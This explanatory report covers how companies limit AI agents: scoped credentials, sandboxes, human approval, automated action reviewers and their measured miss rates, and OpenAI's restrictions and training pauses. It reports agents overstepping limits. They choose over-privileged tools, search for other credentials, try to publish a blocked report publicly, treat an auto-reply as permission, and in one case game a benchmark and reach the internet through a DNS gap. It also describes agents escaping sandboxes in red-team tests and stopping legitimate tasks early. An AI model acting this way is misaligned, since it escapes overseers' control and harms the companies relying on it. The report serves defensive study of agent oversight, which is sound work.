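Short-lived credentials are most useful against theft. If an attacker copies a one-hour token halfway through its life, it will work for only another 30 minutes. Short lifetimes do less to limit an agent's own mistakes, since 30 minutes is long enough for 200 deletions as quick as the one at PocketOS. Preventing those requires a credential with a narrow scope.

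### Tools and the sandbox

An accounting connector might let an agent look up invoices, change a vendor's bank details and close accounts. An invoice agent needs only the lookup. OpenAI warns that approving a familiar service is different from approving every action it offers, and that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. It advises companies to block new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them, and to test tools both individually and together.

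The sandbox limits what the agent can do outside those tools. For the invoice agent, it might contain one folder of invoices and allow network connections only to the accounting system and the model provider. If the agent followed hidden instructions in a fake invoice to upload the vendor list to a website, the connection would fail. The agent could still leak small amounts of data through an allowed connection, for instance by writing one vendor's bank details in the reference line of a payment to another.

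OpenAI describes a coding agent that has to fix a bug in a private repository containing planted instructions to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The repository's rules block both changes. The agent can propose a fix but cannot merge it, and network limits help contain whatever else it tries. It may still waste time or propose something harmful, but a person or another check has to accept the proposal before it reaches customers.

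A sandbox can fail through the services its builders leave available inside it. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages through a software-installation service. Such a service needs as much scrutiny as an internet connection.

### Limits in the receiving system

OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system should enforce payment limits. The limit then holds no matter which tool the agent uses or what hidden instructions it receives.

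A Microsoft developer blog describes a way to limit which data an agent can read. In its example, the agent's token contains a customer number (178) and a region (the USA). The server that holds the stock records filters its results by those values, so the agent sees only that customer's stocks in that region, whatever it requests. This protection works only if the token's designer chooses the right values.

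When an agent's job includes dangerous actions, OpenAI asks companies to define a recovery path, and a delay often provides one. A company might keep a deleted vendor record for 30 days, or hold the invoice agent's payments until the next morning. The agent must not have permission to empty the archive or shorten the delay. Every route to the action needs the same protection, which Railway's older software route lacked. A delay does not help after the agent has sent confidential data to a stranger.

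### Logs, stopping and revoking

After a mistaken renewal, the company would need to know who started the task, which agent carried it out, whether anyone approved the payment and what the renewal commits the company to. OpenAI's list of the minimum that logs should record includes these points, the destination of each action and any decision to block it. OpenAI also suggests removing or hiding sensitive content in logs, because storing every prompt in full would give an attacker another set of customer records to steal.

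If the agent is still working, the company has to both stop it and revoke its credentials. Ending the task may not cancel a token the agent has already passed to another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

Suppose the invoice agent gives a scheduling service a one-hour token at 10:00 to submit 30 payments, and a supervisor stops the agent at 10:05. The scheduler can still submit payments until 11:00. If the supervisor instead revokes the token and forgets to stop the agent, the remaining payments fail. But the agent may look for another way to complete its task, and the bank may already have accepted some payments. OpenAI therefore recommends that companies be able to both stop an agent and revoke its tokens, check that any delegated work has stopped, and practise these steps before they give an agent broad autonomy.

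### Microsoft and GitHub

Microsoft's system mainly controls which agents can obtain a token, while the system at GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, limits what a token can access within GitHub.

Microsoft now offers Entra Agent ID to all customers. It gives each agent its own identity, including agents built on some other companies' platforms. An administrator creates these identities from a template called a blueprint. In Microsoft's example, a sales assistant has a separate agent identity for each of the five teams that use it, such as North America and start-ups. Because the identities share a blueprint, the administrator can apply one policy to all five.

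An agent that uses several systems typically needs a separate token for each, and Entra rechecks company policy whenever the agent requests one. Microsoft also requires a human sponsor for every agent and notifies the company when that person leaves or changes jobs. The sponsor requirement addresses a common weakness of old automated accounts, which can keep their access for years after everyone has forgotten their purpose.

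The blueprint makes central control convenient, but it also gives the five sales agents a shared point of failure. According to Microsoft, a blueprint holds the credentials that its agents use to request tokens, and the agents inherit permissions granted to it. The Swiss security firm Compass Security warns that if an attacker obtains a blueprint's credentials, every agent created from it may be affected.

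Much also depends on the settings. Microsoft advises administrators to start with a short list of essential permissions and add more as needed, and it prevents agents from inheriting some of the most powerful ones. But a blueprint can still pass on up to 40 listed permissions for each of 10 applications. Microsoft also warns that Entra allows every token request unless a company sets a policy to block unapproved agents. Each token still carries only the permissions that someone granted, but this is a surprisingly loose default for a product meant to restrict agents.

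Investigators may also have extra work. Microsoft says one of its main activity logs records agents as either applications or users, so investigators have to compare it with sign-in records to identify which entries came from agents.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a GitHub assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools. If its user connects it with an older type of token that isn't limited to particular repositories, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can open. In an attack reported in 2025 that exploited this kind of access, text in a public repository got an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

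GitHub also offers narrower tokens. One restricted to reading the public repository would have prevented the attack. Applications built for GitHub can use tokens that expire after an hour and cover only specific repositories and permissions. But if the user then asks the assistant to fix broken code, the assistant will need write permission.

Neither system solves the invoice problem by itself. Entra can refuse the invoice agent a token for the payment system, but once the agent has one, the payment system has to distinguish an invoice from a renewal. OpenAI's workspace agents come somewhat closer because administrators can restrict the values that an action accepts, but somebody still has to anticipate that the agent might try to renew a contract.

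### Permissions chosen for each task

Companies usually grant permissions by role because nobody has time to choose them for every job an employee does. Software could choose them for an agent, since the agent's tasks arrive as text. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system in which three checks must all allow a permission:

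1. A fixed list sets the most that each department's agents may have.
2. A small language model reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs.
3. Written rules forbid certain combinations, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites, except in departments whose work requires both.

The test used an invented company with six departments, 15 permissions and 600 tasks, 500 for training the small model and 100 for testing. Noyan gave each permission a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk. An agent with all 15 permissions scores 31.

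| Access given to the agent | Average risk score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | None |
| Department list only | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Department list and task prediction | 4.85 | 84.4% |
| All three checks | 4.85 | 84.4% |

Of the remaining 4.85 points, only about 0.53 came from permissions the task didn't need. Choosing permissions by task therefore removed far more unnecessary access than choosing them by department.

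But the system also denied at least one necessary permission in 23% of the tasks. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 32%. These denials improve the risk score, since a system that denied everything would achieve a 100% reduction. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use that allowed fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a necessary permission. No version met the full standard. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, predicted the permissions, it wrongly denied something in only 11% of tasks. But it gave unnecessary access in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings.

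The rules against certain combinations of permissions made no difference while the small model was working. Noyan then tested the rules as a backup for when an attacker has bypassed the model. They reduced three departments' access by 11.5–13.6% and blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in the data department. Of the blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in a forbidden combination. The system had removed one permission in advance because the department's list also contained the other. Checking the combination only when an agent tries to use it should avoid most of these errors, but Noyan did not test that version.

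Every test task was legitimate, so the 84.4% measures how much access the system removed, not how many attacks it stopped. An attacker who can alter the task description may get the small model to grant more access. Noyan also concludes that the list of permissions is too coarse. A single permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants, and it covered both harmless and highly sensitive records. The invoice agent would have the same problem. Any system with a single "make a payment" permission would grant it for Tuesday's invoices, and the agent could then use it for the renewal.

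Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however capable it becomes. That is true, but a more capable agent may be better at obtaining credentials it was not given. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained such credentials.

### Agents that choose more power than they need

An agent's permissions may still let it choose between a narrow tool and a powerful one. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated tasks to find out which it would use. In one, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager, and any of six tools can do this. Three go through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three use much greater authority, for example by writing directly to the database.

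Each ordinary tool fails on the first attempt with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted an agent as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool within five turns, before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

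Errors made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use a powerful tool. It began with one in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. General safety training did not reliably help. One method made a Qwen model refuse far more harmful requests, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Such training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, but in these tasks the request is harmless and the problem is how the agent carries it out.

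*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the tasks on eight models and found that the original measure misses a lot of over-privileged tool use. It doesn't count an agent as over-privileged if the agent tries each ordinary tool once and then writes directly to the database, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. The researchers therefore also counted any use of a powerful tool. They added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and told the agent to prefer the least powerful one and to retry after an error. These are the results for four of the models, before and after both changes.

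| Model | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

Kimi looks fairly careful in the first column, but without help it eventually used a powerful tool in almost nine out of ten tasks. Labels alone mostly affected how soon agents used a powerful tool. With labels but no instruction, DeepSeek-v3.2 waited longer before using one but did so in 71.3% of tasks, up from 62.9%.

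Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without help. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, and stopped to report the problem. A company might well prefer this to an agent that writes directly to the database, but an employee would then have to do the job. With the instruction and no labels, Claude completed 32.0% of the tasks, probably because it was also instructed to try again. Some of its low completion rate therefore came from not retrying, rather than from avoiding powerful tools.

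Using the powerful tools is sometimes more justified than it looks in the simulation. An agent cannot predict whether the next attempt will succeed, and in a real company the ordinary tool might be broken all day. Even so, a sensible employee would try again or ask someone before using master credentials to update a manager's name. The simplest protection is to withhold the powerful tools from agents that never need them.

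Training agents to use only the authority each task requires may reduce the conflict between caution and usefulness. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports training a small model this way on 1,500 tasks. On 500 new tasks, safe completion rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and events in which the agent exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from one selected training run, so a typical run might do worse.

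### Who pays for tight access

Tight limits make agents less useful because nobody knows in advance everything a job will require. That uncertainty is also one reason to use an agent instead of a conventional program. If a company runs 200 agent tasks a day and 23% of them lack a necessary permission, the rate in Noyan's test, 46 tasks will stop. Somebody will have to spend nearly four hours a day resolving them, at five minutes each.

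*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes letting an agent's access grow and shrink during the work. The agent starts with very little and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set, by spending from a budget that gradually refills. The price rises with the power of the permission, so reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. It also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, through the multiplier

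s = 1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. The main example forbids an agent to combine untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. With one of the three, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. A third would make the price infinite, so the system refuses it.

The invoice agent would run into this rule every day, because it reads email from strangers, looks up bank details and makes payments. Dropping its mailbox access before paying would not help, because the system records what the agent has been able to read. The company would have to split the work into separate sessions and have a person start the second, or accept a weaker rule. Parkinson and colleagues present the design as a proposal for others to test, and leave open whether it can limit agents without blocking legitimate work.

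Wrongly denying a permission mostly hurts the employee who needed it, for example to pay an invoice that day. OpenAI warns that if controls make ordinary work too difficult, employees may turn to tools that the company supervises less. Overly broad access causes harm less frequently, but often to outsiders, such as the car-rental firms that lost a day's service because of an overly broad token at PocketOS. Administrators hear within hours when they grant too little access but may hear nothing for years when they grant too much, which helps explain why companies gave out excessive permissions long before they had agents. One analysis that Parkinson and colleagues cite found that users and programs in company cloud systems used only 1% of the permissions they held.

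## Limits on action: human approval and automated review

An agent that pays invoices has to be able to make payments, so access limits alone can't stop it from making a wrong one. An approval step can, but a company that holds every payment for approval loses most of the benefit of using an agent. Someone therefore has to decide which permitted actions should wait for it.

### OpenAI's proposals in 2023

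OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from December 2023, contains early versions of many controls that products now use. OpenAI argued that a person should authorise decisions that are too important to risk even a small chance of error, such as large, irreversible payments. It also asked whether some actions, such as forming a legal contract, should always need approval. Such a rule would have stopped the invoice agent from renewing the document-signing subscription.

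For less serious actions, OpenAI suggested a ledger that lists what the agent has done. A ledger can cover many more actions than human approval can without slowing the agent, but it is most useful when the user can still undo a mistake.

OpenAI also wanted developers to give agents sensible default behaviour. For example, an agent should assume that users would rather it didn't spend their money, and it should choose the least disruptive way to reach a goal. It should ask when it is unsure what the user wants, though constant questions would make it tiresome to use.

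Finally, users should be able to stop an agent, and any other agents it has started, at any time. But stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If an agent is arranging a meeting for five people and has invited only two, those two may turn up to a meeting that isn't happening. OpenAI proposed that agents prepare for this, for instance with a script that would warn the two guests.

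In the white paper, OpenAI warned that a user with many requests to approve must decide each one quickly, and asked whether measures such as a minimum review time could prevent approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". An agent forbidden to take an action might also email a person and persuade them to take it instead. Because people cannot read logs as fast as agents produce them, OpenAI suggested having a second AI system monitor the first. Several coding agents now work this way.

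### Which actions wait

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on the company's platform, recommends human oversight of payments, deletions, messages to outsiders, bulk changes to data and changes to who has access. A mistake in any of these may be hard to reverse or may affect many people at once. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, require a person's approval.

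The type of action is only a rough guide to its risk, because deleting a temporary folder and deleting a live database can take almost the same command. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval. That would considerably reduce the number of requests, but the system has to recognise when it is uncertain, and agents are often poor at telling which of their answers are wrong.

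A reviewer may also need to change an action rather than just approve or reject it. Amazon's agent service lets a person either confirm an action or take back control to change its details. If only the lid of a $64 kettle is cracked, a supervisor could reduce the refund to $15 instead of refusing it.

### What the reviewer sees

Many approval prompts show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found uninformative prompts in 31. One prompt asked permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

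In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery after seeing the supplier, quantity and maximum price. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. Tsipursky argues that the approval should apply only to the transaction the employee saw, so any important change would require a new decision. The approval prompt should also show the recipient, the money and records involved, and the consequences of going ahead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the action is reversible.

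Even an accurate description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie elsewhere. Suppose an agent asks to send a spreadsheet to the company's outside accountant. The request looks ordinary unless the supervisor knows that the agent copied every employee's bank details into the file an hour earlier.

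*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that ask people to approve a plan instead of each step. People seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, users may reject a plan because it would produce poor software, not because it is dangerous. An agent can also choose a dangerous command while carrying out a good plan.

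### Waiting and refusal

An agent's request for approval can wait months or years in Cloudflare's system, and the company's sample program for expense claims waits seven days. Tsipursky suggests that, once granted, permission for a narrowly defined action might last five minutes. A company could combine these time limits by letting a payment request wait a week for a supervisor but requiring the payment to go out within five minutes of approval.

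An agent that asks for approval should not treat silence or an automatic reply as permission. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as permission.

A refusal doesn't necessarily end the task. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, documentation for a feature of its coding agent Codex, an agent whose action is refused must find a materially safer method or stop and ask the user. Claude Code also gives the agent the reason for a refusal and instructs it not to work around the decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

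This lets long jobs continue, but it relies on the agent to look for a safer method rather than another way to cause the same harm. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which the automated check blocked.

### Approval fatigue

People who see the same kind of prompt all day may stop reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company later put the figure at 97%. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

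These approval rates do not prove that people are careless, since OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which does not get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request when one appears.

Anthropic paid for a test in which 1,053 professional testers worked on code in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

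Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, hardly enough to justify 1,053 human reviews.

But the testers were not protecting their own work, and may have approved commands they would have refused on a company's live database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The experiment is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands among many routine prompts, but much weaker evidence that a finance director who receives two payment requests a week would miss a dangerous one.

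Choosing in advance which actions to review may not help much either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules about what an agent could do. Agents still carried out 148 actions that went too far, and participants had approved 133 of them after their rules told the agent to ask. This system blocked less overreach than one in which people reviewed actions as they arose.

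### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode has a second model review risky actions in place of the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. An action goes through up to three stages:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules.
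2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run, because programmers can review and reverse them later.
3. A model called a classifier judges everything else, including commands, web requests and the use of outside tools.

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information, this time reasoning step by step.

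The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, which may contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier lacks some useful facts. For example, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

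The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or skipping a required review. In one incident behind these rules, an agent ran into a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. The PocketOS deletion started in a similar way.

Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' ordinary work, on real actions that had gone too far, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

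| Test | Error measured | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Harmful action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

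An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave much worse results. It used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or acceptable risk were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions. Over a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. Even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

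Ji and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so these rates are not estimates for everyday use. Their most useful finding is that an agent that cannot run a dangerous command may get the same effect by editing a file. For the second stage, Anthropic had assumed that edits inside a project were easy to review and reverse.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, so the improvement is less likely to have come merely from fixing known examples.

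### How Cursor's reviewer differs

Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a similar sequence. Actions on an approved list run immediately, and others run in a sandbox if possible. The rest go to a classifier, which also receives the user's current request and any custom instructions. The classifier can allow an action, redirect the agent to another approach, or refer the decision to the user.

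Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Cursor's can open files in the project before it decides, so if an agent asks to run a script, the classifier can read it first. This should help with the "setup.py" problem, but it also exposes the classifier to any hostile text in those files. OpenAI warned in 2023 that planted instructions that mislead an agent might also mislead the system monitoring it.

In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak reduced about 12 hours of work by Cursor's own developers to 6,122 labelled examples for their tests. They added artificial cases, such as agents reading secrets or changing live data, because the worst actions were too rare in ordinary work. They also ran cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear.

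The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. Gomes and McPeak publish no miss rate or false-alarm rate. A reviewer that blocked the wrong 4% would produce the same figure, so customers can tell that the system is convenient but not how much harm it prevents.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures for OpenAI's Codex, based on internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to an automated reviewer, which approves 713. After the seven refusals, the agent finds a safer method in four cases and asks the user in three. In separate tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far.

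Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. The reviewer also never sees what happens inside the sandbox, so a model that hides its intentions could do harm there or make a dangerous request look innocent.

### One million actions

The published error rates are easier to compare with an example in which agents propose one million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. The harmful share is invented, and the example also assumes that Anthropic's measured rates would apply to these actions.

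With both checks, the classifier misses 17% of the harmful actions:

1,000 × 0.17 = 170.

It also blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones:

999,000 × 0.004 = 3,996.

The first check alone would let through only 66 harmful actions but block 84,915 harmless ones.

The second check therefore avoids about 81,000 false alarms but lets through 104 more harmful actions. If a person had to spend half a minute on each false alarm, the company would save about 6.5 hours of work for each additional harmful action it let through. That might be a good trade if the harm were an unwanted file, but a terrible one if it were the loss of a customer database.

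With both checks, the classifier would block 4,826 actions, about five in six of them harmless, so users might get into the habit of overriding it. If only ten of the million actions were harmful, the classifier would miss about two and still block nearly 4,000 harmless ones.

The number of harmful actions that pass depends heavily on the test used. It would be 57 at the miss rate for artificial data leaks, 810 at the overall rate that Ji and colleagues found, and 864 at the rate for the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

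The calculation also counts each harmful action once, but an agent may try again after a refusal. If it made three versions of the same harmful request, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 43% of the time. In practice the classifier would probably make similar decisions about similar requests, which would lower that figure. Agents also often choose a safer method after a refusal.

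### Approving each step or being able to intervene

A person who approves nearly everything may not be supervising at all. An executive at the networking company Extreme Networks makes this objection in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, warning that approval can become a ritual. Tomašev and colleagues describe a worse possibility, the "moral crumple zone", in which a company includes a person who has no meaningful control but takes the blame when something goes wrong.

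The executive proposes that people judge results and check that an agent stayed within its limits, rather than review every action. Experienced Claude Code users already seem to work somewhat like this. Someone watching the whole job may notice it going in the wrong direction, which is hard to see from one command.

But the ability to intervene is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. In the TechRadar article's own example, an agent repairs a network at 4 a.m. and makes three other changes that are broader than intended. The person who checks the logs in the morning sees no sign of a problem. At PocketOS, a stop button would have been little use because the deletion took nine seconds.

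The reply is therefore strongest for work that the company can undo. The only chance to stop an irreversible action may be before it happens, so approval is still worth requiring. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even when its auto mode is on. Approval requests need to be rare enough for reviewers to take them seriously.

Companies can also make careless approval less likely. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring a written justification in unusual situations and letting routine work through without interruption. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody review work if they benefit from its approval. For example, a sales manager whose bonus depends on closing a contract should not approve the agent's discount.

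Tsipursky proposes testing reviewers with a simulated purchase in which the agent changes an important term without flagging it. A supervisor who approves 98 genuine purchases and refuses two simulated ones is doing excellent work, even though her approval rate is 98%. If she approves all 100, the company needs another control before it gives the agent a real budget.

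## Restrictions adopted because of severe risk

The company that runs an agent sets the agent's permissions and approval steps but does not decide which models are available or what their developers let them do. In 2026, AI developers delayed models and withheld features because they feared severe harm. Security agencies and banks tried to limit agents for similar reasons.

These restrictions are evidence of what the people who adopted them believe. A company that delays a product gives up revenue, so a delay is stronger evidence of its concern than a speech is. But the company may have misjudged the risk or may want to look careful after an embarrassing incident, and calling a model dangerous also advertises how capable it is.

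### The Critical threshold

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards a model with those capabilities would need. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and its top level is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and turn them into working attacks without human help;
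- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Both tests concern a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. Even a perfectly obedient model could be rated Critical, because it might obey criminals.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human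 experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account.

One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to use judgement and chose the more cautious answer. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. It can also change the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was already rewriting it in August, before it had finished assessing Astra. The company said it wanted the new version to cover training as well as deployment.

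### What OpenAI restricted

The Critical rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, but it came with several limits.

| Who is using Astra | Limit |
|---|---|
| All customers | The model refuses harmful cyber requests, and a monitor checks its reasoning and actions |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | The model refuses a wider range of cyber requests |
| Customers doing advanced security work | Only a small group of testers at first, then members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders |
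| OpenAI's own researchers | The strictest isolation rules apply, with monitoring whenever the model uses tools |

In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate filters may stop some of the requests that get past the model.

The monitor matters more to an ordinary business. If it flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review it, but if a company runs its own agent through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that false alarms can interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity, including long-running tasks. For example, an invoice agent might stop after paying 60 of 100 bills, and somebody would have to work out which bills it had paid before restarting it.

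On 5 November OpenAI released another model that it rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a small group of vetted customers got it first. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to everyone approved for Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack testing. The company says its researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures support the rating, but they also support giving defenders access, since Firefox's developer has begun releasing fixes. In practice, a Critical rating has led OpenAI to restrict who can use a capability rather than ban it.

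### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face breach. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped for two weeks all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it writes, and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems that examine the whole record. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

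The second pause began after an agent in training got onto the internet on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent's task was to use a stored copy of the web to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried and failed to reach other search engines. It guessed that the question came from a known benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's files from the stored web and searched them for the answer. It also found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot.

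In its safety case, the structured argument that the work was safe enough to go ahead, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It also abandoned training the model involved, even though the training rewards had correctly penalised what the agent did. When OpenAI later announced that work had resumed, it referred to training and internal use, which suggests that customers' agents had kept running.

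Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the agent's breach within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Staff therefore missed the August target by about two hours, unless they cut off the agent itself sooner or did not treat the alert as one of the most serious.

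In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the company's summary of its safeguards. This would save little time if most of the two and a half hours was spent deciding what to do.

The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, and says none gave agents an easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

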